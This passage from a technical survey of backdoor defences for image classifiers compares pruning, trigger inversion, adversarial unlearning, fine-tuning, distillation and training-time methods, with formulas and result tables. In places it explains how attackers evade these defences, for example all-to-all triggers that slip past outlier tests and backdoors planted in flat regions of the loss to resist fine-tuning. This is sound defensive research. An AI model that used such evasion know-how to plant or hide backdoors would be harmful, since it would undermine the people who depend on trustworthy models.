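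Attacks with many targets are a more direct threat. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends each class to a different wrong class, so it affects every output neuron. If all ten neurons change by similar amounts during unlearning, none is an outlier, and ULRL has nothing to reset. Even if it flags some, it can reset at most two, so most neurons get only ordinary fine-tuning. Min, Pham and Sun do not test any attack of this kind.

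The ULRL paper acknowledges that the method may miss neurons when many are affected, that an attacker could exploit this, and that the outlier test may fail if the whole layer is compromised. It claims that resetting the top two neurons would still work against an attacker who targets more, but reports no experiment to support this. For a fully compromised layer, it suggests resetting every output neuron, with slower training as the drawback. Its own results suggest a more serious drawback, since resetting all ten neurons lowered the WaNet network's accuracy by 32 points.

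Defences that do not single out neurons avoid this problem. Pang and colleagues tested their defence on an all-to-all version of BadNets with 10% poison. It reduced the ASR from 90.0% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while fine-tuning left an ASR of 34.4%. Fine-Pruning did better, with an ASR of 3.0% and slightly higher accuracy.

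## Unlearning adversarial examples and reconstructed triggers

Pruning and reinitialisation both begin by searching for the weights that carry the backdoor. A defender can instead search for a pattern that has the same effect as the trigger, and train the network to ignore it. The training is simple, but the search for the pattern depends on what the defender assumes about the trigger.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each class

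Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. Making a clean network classify every image as a speed-limit sign should take a large change to each image. If the network has a backdoor for that class, adding the trigger is enough, and attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. The defender therefore looks for a class that needs an unusually small change.

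For each class $t$, they search for a set of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; L\bigl(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\bigr) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

A pixel with a mask value of 1 takes the new colour, and one with a value of 0 keeps its old colour. The first term pushes the model to classify every clean image with the pattern added as class $t$. The second term adds up the mask values, which keeps the pattern small. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the model classifies more than 99% of the images with the pattern as $t$.

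The defender then compares the sizes of the masks. Each class's anomaly index is the distance between its mask size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. The defender flags a class if its mask is small and its index is above 2. Suppose five classes have masks of size 12, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, the distances are 88, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and their median is 10. The first class has an index of 88/14.8, or 5.9, and the second has an index of 0.7, so the defender treats the first as the target but not the second.

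The index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks tested and below 2 for all the matching clean networks. For the four networks with BadNets backdoors, the search put the pattern in the right place. On traffic signs, it recovered a pattern of size 14.7 for a trigger of 16 pixels. For the two networks with Trojan backdoors, the patterns appeared elsewhere in the image and were much smaller than the real triggers, with a size of 311 against 3,481 in one case.

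To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues trained each network for one pass, usually on a tenth of the original training data. They added the reconstructed pattern to a fifth of the images and kept every label correct. The ASR fell to between 0% and 6.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Training with the real trigger worked only slightly better. Training on clean images alone left an ASR of at least 93% on the four BadNets networks, so removing the backdoor from those networks depended on the reconstructed pattern.

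Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed patterns to choose neurons for pruning. On the BadNets networks, this worked about as well as unlearning once they had found the right layer. On one of the Trojan networks, pruning 30% of the neurons in a layer cut the reconstructed pattern's success rate to 10.1% but left the real trigger's at 87.3%, compared with 3.7% after unlearning. They argue that pruning needs a closer match between the reconstructed pattern and the real trigger than unlearning does. However, training on clean images alone reduced this network's attack success rate to 10.9%, so most of unlearning's advantage may come from ordinary fine-tuning.

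The method depends on the trigger being small, fixed and aimed at a few classes. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the anomaly index fell below the threshold once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. With that many targets the outlier test fails, but the search still works. When all 43 classes were targets, unlearning the patterns for all of them reduced the average ASR to 2.8%. The size limit probably explains why Neural Cleanse changed nothing for Blended and SIG in the TSBD comparison. Both triggers cover the whole image, and if the test flags no class, the defender has no pattern to unlearn.

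Several triggers for one class are less of a problem. With nine triggers in different positions, one search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and unlearning brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. A trigger that works only on images from certain classes requires a search for every pair of classes. On a network that recognises 1,283 faces, even the basic search takes 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

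### BTI-DBF: separating the benign features first

A mask and a set of colours can't represent a warp, or noise that changes from image to image. A defender can avoid this limitation by examining the network's internal features as well as the pixels. *UNICORN* (2023) argues that searching directly for the trigger may find a change that lacks the trigger's effects, and constrains the search using the internal activations that a backdoor produces regardless of the image's content.

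BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, begins with the features that the network uses for its ordinary task. Let $g(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $h$ the rest of the network. The defender learns a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_m \; L\bigl(h(g(x)\odot m),\, y\bigr) - L\bigl(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\bigr).$$

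The first term selects features that are enough to classify clean images correctly. The second makes the remaining features as useless as possible for that task, and the defender attributes those features to the backdoor. The defender then generates a change to each image that keeps its benign features nearly the same while moving the others as far as possible, and fine-tunes the network on the changed images with their true labels.

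Neither step involves a target class, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the search for each one, and the trigger need not be small. BTI-DBF instead assumes that benign and backdoor features are separate, but even if they are, the mask may fail to separate them. *BAN* (2024) points out that the objective places no limit on the mask, which can fill up with ones, leaving no features for the backdoor and nothing for the second step to change. *BAN* fixes this by replacing the first step with its own method.

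*REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF reconstructed the BadNets trigger well, but that its pattern for Blended differed greatly from the real trigger. Zhu and colleagues also argue that BTI-DBF fails when clean and backdoor features overlap. They cite an ASR of 80.88% on Narcissus, but their table lists that figure under Neural Cleanse and gives 1.44% for BTI-DBF. The table does support their argument on SIG, another clean-label attack, where the ASR was still 83% after BTI-DBF.

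### I-BAU: one problem instead of two

Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF complete the search before they start to repair the network. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, treat searching and repairing as a single problem, the min-max problem introduced earlier, here averaged over $n$ clean images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\bigr).$$

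$\delta$ can have any shape or position, provided its size stays within the bound $\epsilon$. The search accepts any misclassification rather than aiming for a particular class, so the defender does not need to assume how many classes are targets.

The formula resembles ordinary adversarial training, which protects a network against small deliberate changes to individual images:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \; L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\bigr).$$

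Here each image has its own worst change $\delta_i$, whereas I-BAU shares one $\delta$ across images to imitate a fixed trigger. Sharing also helps the repair generalise to new images. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues derive a bound on the error when the trigger is present. This bound does not grow with the number of pixels, unlike the one for ordinary adversarial training.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between searching for $\delta$ and updating the weights as though $\delta$ were fixed. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing search algorithm, and the ASR fell slowly and erratically. One reason is that the algorithm adds changes computed for separate images, and these can cancel out. Another is that holding $\delta$ fixed is justified only if it is the worst possible change, which a short search rarely finds.

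#### What the implicit hypergradient adds

The worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, so it moves whenever they change. I-BAU takes this into account. If $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the average loss, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta H + (\nabla_\theta\,\delta)^\top\, \nabla_\delta H.$$

The first term is the gradient that ordinary adversarial training uses. The second adds the effect that the weights have by moving $\delta$, and the sum is called the hypergradient. To find $\nabla_\theta\,\delta$ without retracing the search, I-BAU uses the implicit function theorem:

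$$\nabla_\theta\,\delta = -\bigl(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H\bigr)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H.$$

A made-up example with one weight and one pixel shows the benefit. Let $H = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and $\theta = 2$. The worst $\delta$ is 2, and the worst-case loss, $\theta^2/2$, has a slope of 2 at this weight. If the search stops early at $\delta = 1$, the ordinary gradient is only 1. The formula gives $\nabla_\theta\,\delta = 1$, and $\nabla_\delta H = \theta - \delta = 1$, so the second term adds 1 and the hypergradient is 2, which matches the slope of the worst-case loss. In effect, I-BAU updates the weights as if the search had gone further.

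The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$, but in a neural network it is approximate. The formula for $\nabla_\theta\,\delta$ strictly holds only where $\nabla_\delta H = 0$, and there the second term is zero anyway. Zeng and colleagues justify using it elsewhere by analogy with optimisation methods that tolerate errors in their second derivatives. The experimental evidence is again a better justification. Against BadNets, I-BAU was much more stable than simple alternation and stopped the attack with one update of the weights.

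#### I-BAU's original results

In 2021 I-BAU looked like the strongest defence. With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, it cut the ASR of seven single-target attacks to between 3% and 18% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Against an all-to-all attack, it left an ASR of 10.5% and lowered accuracy by six points, while Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 82.9%. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring an attack's ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of one Trojan attack to 4% but lowered accuracy by eight points.

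These CIFAR-10 results depended on a generous stopping rule. For each attack, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to that of the most effective rival defence. A defender who cannot measure the ASR does not know which rival that is. In later comparisons by other groups, I-BAU's average ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 15% to 50%.

### SAU: examples that fool both networks

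A single $\delta$ poorly approximates a trigger that changes from image to image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore goes back to a separate change for every image, but uses the original backdoored network to decide which changes matter.

If the trigger alters an image by no more than the bound $\epsilon$, any triggered image that fools the network is an adversarial example, an image with a small change that makes the network err. A network that resisted every adversarial example within the bound would have no working backdoor, but removing the backdoor requires far less. When Wei and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training on a Tiny ImageNet network, the share of images with an adversarial example exceeded the ASR by as much as 96 percentage points. Training against all these examples lowers accuracy, and most of them have nothing to do with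 the trigger.

SAU narrows down the adversarial examples by comparing the original network with the copy being repaired. Suppose the copy still classifies an image of a cat with the trigger on it as "aeroplane", the target class. The original network does too, because the trigger worked on it from the start. Any triggered image that still works therefore gets the same wrong label from both networks. Wei and colleagues call changed images with this property shared adversarial examples. If a change makes only the copy misclassify the image, or the two networks give different wrong labels, it is not a surviving trigger and the defender can ignore it.

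By this argument, the shared examples include the working triggered images, but they may not all resemble the trigger, because the copy also inherits ordinary weaknesses from the original. SAU's approximation is therefore a smaller set of candidate examples than ordinary adversarial training uses, found without reconstructing the trigger.

To find a shared example, the defender starts from a clean image $x$ and searches for a change $\delta$ that makes both networks wrong and keeps their answers alike:

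$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Bigl[L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\bigr) + L\bigl(f_{\text{bd}}(x+\delta), y\bigr)\Bigr] - \lambda_4\, D_{\text{JS}}\bigl(p_\theta(x+\delta),\, p_{\text{bd}}(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

Here $f_{\text{bd}}$ is the original network, $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{bd}}$ are the two networks' class probabilities, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how far apart these are. Each search takes five steps. The defender then updates the copy to lower

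$$\lambda_1\, L\bigl(f_\theta(x), y\bigr) - \lambda_2 \log\bigl(1 - p_{\theta,\tilde y}(x+\delta)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the original network's answer on the changed image, and the second term applies only if that answer is wrong. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second penalises the copy for agreeing with the original's mistake. Unlike I-BAU, SAU doesn't insist on the correct label for a changed image, and any answer other than $\tilde y$ will do.

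Wei and colleagues tested both halves on Tiny ImageNet by replacing each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. The figures are percentages averaged over BadNets, Blended and LF.

| Examples | What the copy has to do | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Disagree with the original's mistake | 51.1 | 0.7 |
| Shared | Give the correct label | 37.4 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary adversarial | Disagree with the original's mistake | 52.9 | 55.5 |
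| Ordinary adversarial | Give the correct label | 46.6 | 18.1 |

The choice of examples accounts for the low ASR, and the weaker requirement on the copy preserves accuracy. The weaker requirement is of little use by itself. When Wei and colleagues combined it with ordinary adversarial examples, more than half of the triggered images still activated the backdoor.

In Wei and colleagues' main comparison, SAU left an average ASR of 2.5% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. I-BAU had the next lowest ASR, at 15.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks but left WaNet at 85.8%. Wei and colleagues attribute the WaNet result to the size of its trigger. The largest change that WaNet makes to a pixel averages 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, while SAU searches only for changes up to 0.2. This can't be the whole explanation,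 because a white BadNets patch on a dark image also exceeds 0.2, and SAU reduced BadNets to 0.5% on the same dataset. SAU's guarantee doesn't cover triggers outside this bound, but the defence may still work against them.

### BI-BAU: making the network forget the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues aim to remove a backdoor so completely that an attacker has nothing left to revive. Their method, BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning), draws on continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks often lose an earlier task when they learn a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers usually try to prevent. BI-BAU is designed to cause this forgetting, but only for the backdoor.

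Zhu and colleagues describe the network's history as three tasks. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the network learns the clean task to reach $\theta_c$, then the backdoor to reach $\theta_b$, and then undergoes unlearning to reach $\theta_u$. They define complete backdoor unlearning as a return to the network's outputs at $\theta_c$ on both clean and triggered images, which is a stricter criterion than a low ASR.

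In ordinary poisoned training, the network trains on both tasks together but learns the backdoor first, with the ASR peaking within five passes through the data. To justify their sequence, Zhu and colleagues trained a network on the two tasks one at a time and reached similar accuracy and ASR in both orders. They tested only BadNets, whose patch is easy to distinguish from the rest of an image, so the result may not hold for attacks that blend the two tasks.

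#### The alignment and orthogonality condition

To work out which training would undo the backdoor, they treat the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights:

$$f_{\theta'}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + \bigl\langle \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x),\; \theta' - \theta \bigr\rangle.$$

They then derive a condition for every unlearning example $x_u$:

$$\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b - \theta_c), \qquad \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_u) \perp (\theta_c - \theta_0).$$

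The gradient of an unlearning example has to be parallel to the weight change that the backdoor caused, so that training can reverse that change. It also has to be orthogonal to the weight change that the clean task caused, so that the reversal does not affect the clean task.

Suppose a network has only two weights, again with invented numbers. The clean task moves them from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and the backdoor then moves them to (4, 3). Unlearning should lower only the second weight, which undoes the backdoor and leaves the clean task alone. But if the backdoor had moved the weights to (5, 3), its direction would be (1, 3), which is not at right angles to the clean direction (1, 0). No unlearning example could then satisfy both halves of the condition, because moving the weights against the backdoor direction would also move them against the clean direction.

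Zhu and colleagues call the condition necessary, but their proof assumes that the clean and backdoor tasks are initially orthogonal, which they acknowledge is often false. In "low-orthogonality" attacks such as Refool, SIG and Narcissus, the directions of the two tasks overlap, so the condition is at best a guide.

#### Generating the examples and updating the network

The defender knows neither $\theta_c$ nor the trigger, so they cannot check the condition directly. Zhu and colleagues turn it into a requirement on the unlearning examples. The backdoored network should assign each example to the target class, and a clean network should classify it correctly, as happens with real triggered images. Since the defender has no clean network, BI-BAU uses the network being repaired as a stand-in and alternates between improving the examples and improving the network. This follows the pattern of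 expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other.

In the first step, the defender fixes the weights and searches for a change to each clean image $x$, giving $\tilde x = x + \delta$, that maximises

$$-L\bigl(f_{\text{bd}}(\tilde x),\, t\bigr) - \lambda_1\, \ell_{\text{kd}} + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\text{prior}}.$$

The first term makes the backdoored network classify the image as the target class $t$. The second, a distillation loss, keeps the image recognisable to the network under repair by keeping that network's output close to both the true label and the backdoored network's output on the unchanged image. SAU instead searches for images that both networks misclassify.

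The third term carries the alignment condition over from weights to features:

$$\ell_{\text{prior}} = \bigl\langle z(\tilde x) - z(x),\; w_{\text{bd}} - w \bigr\rangle - \cos\Bigl(\beta + k\,\frac{\pi}{2}\Bigr).$$

Here $z$ denotes the features that enter the classifier layer, $w_{\text{bd}}$ and $w$ are that layer's weights in the original network and the one under repair, and $\beta$ is the angle between the change in features and the image's original features. The inner product favours changes in the backdoor's direction. It is zero until the repair begins, because the two networks start out identical. The cosine term is largest when $\beta$ is $180° - 90°k$. This is a right angle when $k = 1$, which interferes least with the clean task, and 180° when $k = 0$, so that the search pushes directly against the image's original features.

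In the second step, the defender fixes the changed images and updates the weights to minimise the loss on clean images plus

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde x),\, y\bigr) + \frac{\gamma_1}{1 + (\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_u\, (\theta_b-\theta)} + \gamma_2\, (\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_c\, (\theta_b-\theta).$$

The first term trains the network to predict the true label of each changed image. $F_c$ and $F_u$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs on clean and changed images respectively. The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images, a technique normally used in continual learning to prevent forgetting. The middle term is its inverse, and encourages forgetting by shrinking as the weights that matter for changed images move away from their backdoored values.

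This procedure is the targeted version, which requires the defender to know the target class and leaves that class's images out of the unlearning. The untargeted version replaces the first term of the search with $L(f_{\text{bd}}(\tilde x), y)$, so that any wrong answer from the backdoored network counts. It also uses all the clean images. Knowing the target did not help. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the untargeted version left an average ASR of 1.4% and the targeted version 4.8%, with the same accuracy. A third version adapts the losses to models that match images with text.

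#### The price in clean accuracy

The untargeted version lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average in those tests. Zhu and colleagues accept this loss in order to remove the backdoor thoroughly, because aligning with the backdoor necessarily interferes with the clean task when the two overlap. The losses were indeed largest for the clean-label attacks, at 10.5 points for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus.

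An attacker who knows the defence can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues strengthened Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch by training the network to give triggered images nearly the same features as clean images of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced the ASR to 2.3% and 9.6%, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%, and a defender might well reject a model that loses 17 points even if the backdoor is gone.

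The attack-specific settings are a greater concern. Zhu and colleagues use $k = 0.8$ for most attacks, but $k = 0.4$ for Refool and $k = 0.2$ for SIG, Narcissus, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. For these five attacks they also make the learning rate five times higher and $\gamma_2$ a hundred times smaller. BI-BAU's results on the hardest attacks therefore rely partly on knowing which attack was used, and a real defender would not know this. A defender could use the stronger settings every time, but lowering $k$ reduces accuracy, and the paper does not report how the full set of stronger settings would affect a network with an ordinary backdoor.

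#### Ablations and running time

Zhu and colleagues divided BI-BAU's four additions to adversarial training into two that protect accuracy (the distillation loss and the penalty on changing important clean weights) and two that target the backdoor (the alignment term and the inverse penalty). The table gives percentages averaged over the BadNets, Refool, Input-Aware and ISSBA attacks. Retuned ASR is the attack success rate after an attacker briefly trains the repaired network on data that includes a few poisoned samples.

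| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR | Retuned ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3 | 99.5 | – |
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 5.3 | 65.7 |
| With the accuracy pair | 87.1 | 10.2 | 74.6 |
| With the backdoor pair | 80.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| With both pairs (BI-BAU) | 84.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

Plain adversarial training already removed most of the visible backdoor, so the additions can improve the ASR by only a few points. They mainly affect the hidden backdoor that remains. The backdoor pair cut the ASR after retuning from 65.7% to 6.8% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the accuracy pair recovered most of that loss. The test does not separate the two terms within each pair, so it can't show whether the alignment term or the inverse penalty contributes more. It also omits SIG and Narcissus, for which BI-BAU needed its special settings.

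On CIFAR-10, 20 passes of BI-BAU with a ResNet-18 took 418 seconds, compared with 308 for the standard training it builds on. With a vision transformer, they took 947 and 578 seconds. BI-BAU was somewhat slower than I-BAU and SAU because it takes more steps to search for each example. It was faster than Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, the slowest methods in the comparison, but much slower than CLP, which took about two seconds.

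## Fine-tuning, distillation and training-time defences on small and large datasets

Pruning, resetting and adversarial unlearning all start by searching for the backdoor in the weights or the input. Fine-tuning and distillation skip this search and change only how the network trains on clean images. A third group of defences works with the poisoned training data, which most defenders don't have access to.

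### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

Fine-tuning on clean images removes some backdoors but barely weakens others. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 1.7% for BadNets and 1.3% for WaNet, but only to 82.2% for Blended and 93.9% for LF.

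Most of the Blended network's neurons had hardly changed after 100 passes through the clean images, which the network already classified well. The gradients were tiny, and no larger for the backdoor's neurons than for the others, so fine-tuning did not specifically target the backdoor.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, describe the same problem in terms of the loss. A backdoored network starts with weights that give a low loss on both clean and triggered images, and fine-tuning often stays in that region. The final version, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance Driven Detoxification* (2025), follows the straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, where $t$ is the distance travelled as a fraction of the whole. Near the start, the loss on triggered images rises by about

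$$\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{init}})^\top H\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{init}}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Going twice as far along the line would then weaken the backdoor four times as much, by this measure. The formula holds only close to the starting point, and the expression can be zero in directions where the loss is flat, so it doesn't prove that distance removes a backdoor. It does suggest why a small step is rarely enough.

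### FT-SAM: larger changes to larger weights

FT-SAM, the remedy from Zhu and colleagues, replaces ordinary fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The defender solves

$$\min_w \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w = \text{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|),$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean images, $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. At each step the defender moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Because the weights are temporarily worse, the gradient is much larger than in plain fine-tuning.

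The matrix $T_w$ allows large weights to move further. The approximate solution for the worst change is

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,\nabla L(w)}{\|T_w\nabla L(w)\|_2},$$

so if two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large, its perturbation is a hundred times as large. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because neurons with a large trigger-activated change also tended to have large weights in all ten of their backdoored networks. After FT-SAM, these neurons had shrunk the most. CLP relies on much the same pattern and failed against FC, DFST and LIRA, none of which is among the ten attacks in the FT-SAM comparison.

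The main results cover ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, including an all-to-all version of BadNets on both. The figures are average percentages.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 95.7 | 56.4 | 89.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.8 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| NAD | 91.5 | 23.7 | 49.1 | 25.0 |
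| I-BAU | 88.2 | 5.7 | 52.4 | 60.5 |
| ABL | 65.5 | 23.4 | 47.7 | 3.7 |
| FT-SAM | 92.1 | 2.5 | 52.2 | 1.2 |

FT-SAM also worked with clean data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The ASR stayed below 5% for every attack, and average accuracy was 90.4%. The defender has to choose $\rho$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet. Small values could leave part of a Blended or LF backdoor in place, but a wide range of larger values worked.

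FT-SAM can also follow pruning. Over eight attacks, ANP alone left an average ASR of 26.7%. Adding plain fine-tuning reduced this to 18.8%, and adding FT-SAM reduced it to 2.0%. However, plain fine-tuning after ANP strengthened three of the backdoors, raising the ASR from 26% to 63% for LF, from 16% to 35% for ISSBA and from 0.2% to 6.4% for a clean-label attack.

FT-SAM has been less dependable elsewhere. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), it removed BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10 but left an ASR of 88.1% for Trojan, 49.7% for Blended and 37.5% for SIG. The D3 paper, which uses BackdoorBench's networks and recommended settings, reports an average ASR of 3.9% for FT-SAM over seven attacks. As with TSBD, good results under BackdoorBench's conditions did not carry over to another group's networks.

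### D3: moving away from the backdoored weights

If fine-tuning fails because it stays close to where it began, a defender can reward distance directly. Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) selects some of the network's weights, $\theta_s$, and solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; -\|\theta_s-\theta_{\text{init},s}\|_F + \lambda\max\bigl(0,\; L(\theta)-\varepsilon\bigr),$$

while keeping the overall size of $\theta_s$ fixed. The first term pushes the selected weights away from their backdoored values. The second applies only when the loss on clean images exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 by default. Plain fine-tuning runs out of gradient once the network fits the clean images. Under D3, the weights keep moving until the clean loss reaches its limit.

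The selected weights are those of the linear layers, which in a PreAct-ResNet18 means the classifier. Restricting the distance to one layer reduces the risk that the whole network overfits a small clean set. The limit on the weights' size is necessary because the defender could otherwise increase the distance just by scaling up the classifier's weights, which would hardly change its predictions.

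D3 is closer to Feature Shift Tuning (FST) than the two descriptions suggest. When the classifier's weights $w$ have the same length as the original weights $w^{\text{ori}}$,

$$\|w-w^{\text{ori}}\|^2 = 2\|w^{\text{ori}}\|^2 - 2\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle,$$

so increasing the distance is the same as lowering the inner product that FST penalises. The real differences are that D3 does not start from a random classifier and that it stops trying to improve clean accuracy once the loss is low enough.

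Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the D3 paper reports an average ASR of 0.5% and an accuracy of 91.9% for D3. SAU came closest on ASR, at 1.0%, but its accuracy was two points lower than D3's. FT-SAM had slightly higher accuracy than D3, at 92.5%. D3 also worked at low poisoning ratios, where RNP and TSBD had trouble. With 1% of the data poisoned, its ASR was at most 1.3% on the three attacks tested. With 50% poisoned, the ASR was at most 2.1%, but accuracy fell to between 87% and 89%. Replacing the real clean images with 2,500 synthetic ones from an image generator made almost no difference.

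$\lambda$ is the setting that matters most. Raising it from 10 to 40 increased the Blended network's accuracy from 92.3% to 92.8%, but also increased its ASR from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender who tuned $\lambda$ by clean accuracy would therefore choose 40, despite the much higher ASR.

The paper also tests an attacker who expects fine-tuning and so uses sharpness-aware minimisation while planting the backdoor. This puts the weights in a wide, flat region that is hard to leave by fine-tuning. The table shows the ASR in percent after each defence for the flattest networks tested.

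| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.2 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Blended | 82.2 | 91.9 | 12.6 | 2.7 |

FT-SAM did worse than plain fine-tuning against Blended. FST and D3, which both force the classifier away from its old weights, did much better. But the attack targets fine-tuning in general, and an attacker might do better by exploiting D3's focus on the classifier.

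*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) trains the network to widen the gap in output scores between the backdoor class and the other classes, then prunes channels. It reports strong results on convolutional networks and vision transformers with only 0.1% of clean data.

### NAD: copying a fine-tuned teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tunes in two rounds. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images and keeps it fixed as a teacher. They then fine-tune the original network, the student, on the same images while making its attention maps resemble the teacher's. An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. The defender computes it by squaring each channel's activations and adding them up at every position. If $A(F_T^l)$ and $A(F_S^l)$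 are the teacher's and student's maps at layer $l$, the student minimises

$$L + \beta\sum_l \left\|\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2}\right\|_2.$$

Unlike the student in Pang's method, NAD's student starts with all its weights intact and is trained to match the teacher's attention maps rather than its final outputs.

In the original tests, with 5% of clean data and six attacks, plain fine-tuning cut the average ASR from 99.0% to 37.4%, and NAD cut it to 7.2%. Both methods lowered accuracy by about three points. It is unclear why NAD does so much better. Its teacher was a fine-tuned model that still had an ASR of 72% for Trojan and 75% for a clean-label attack, and the training images contain no triggers. Yet the students had ASRs of 20% and 9% on these attacks. Li and colleagues say that matching the attention maps makes the neurons that respond to the trigger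 behave more like benign ones, but this does not explain how the student becomes cleaner than its teacher.

Most of the advantage disappeared in later comparisons. The figures below are average ASRs in percent, mainly or entirely on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Attacks | Plain fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (NAD) | 6 | 37.4 | 7.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues (FT-SAM) | 10 | 38.8 | 23.7 |
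| Lin and colleagues (TSBD) | 8 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| The D3 paper | 7 | 38.9 | 37.2 |

The last two rows are not independent, because both papers use BackdoorBench's networks and many of their figures for individual attacks are identical. Still, NAD's gain over fine-tuning in those rows is under two points. One likely reason for the small gain is $\beta$, which controls how strongly the student copies the teacher. The later comparisons used recommended settings, whereas Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

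Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, extend NAD by also matching the relations between attention maps of different orders. They report an ASR up to 95% lower than NAD's and accuracy up to 3% higher.

### ABL: isolating suspect samples and unlearning them

The remaining defences need the poisoned training data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the defender controls training but does not know which samples are poisoned. Li and colleagues trained networks on data poisoned by nine attacks. In every case, the loss on the poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. They think attackers will find this weakness hard to avoid, because a trigger that is slow to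 learn makes the attack weak or requires more poisoned samples.

Deleting the samples with the lowest loss would not be enough to prevent a backdoor, because some poisoned samples still have a high loss and the Trojan attack can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 of them. Many clean samples also have a low loss after about 20 passes over the training data. ABL therefore uses gradient ascent twice, first to separate poisoned from clean samples and later to unlearn the backdoor.

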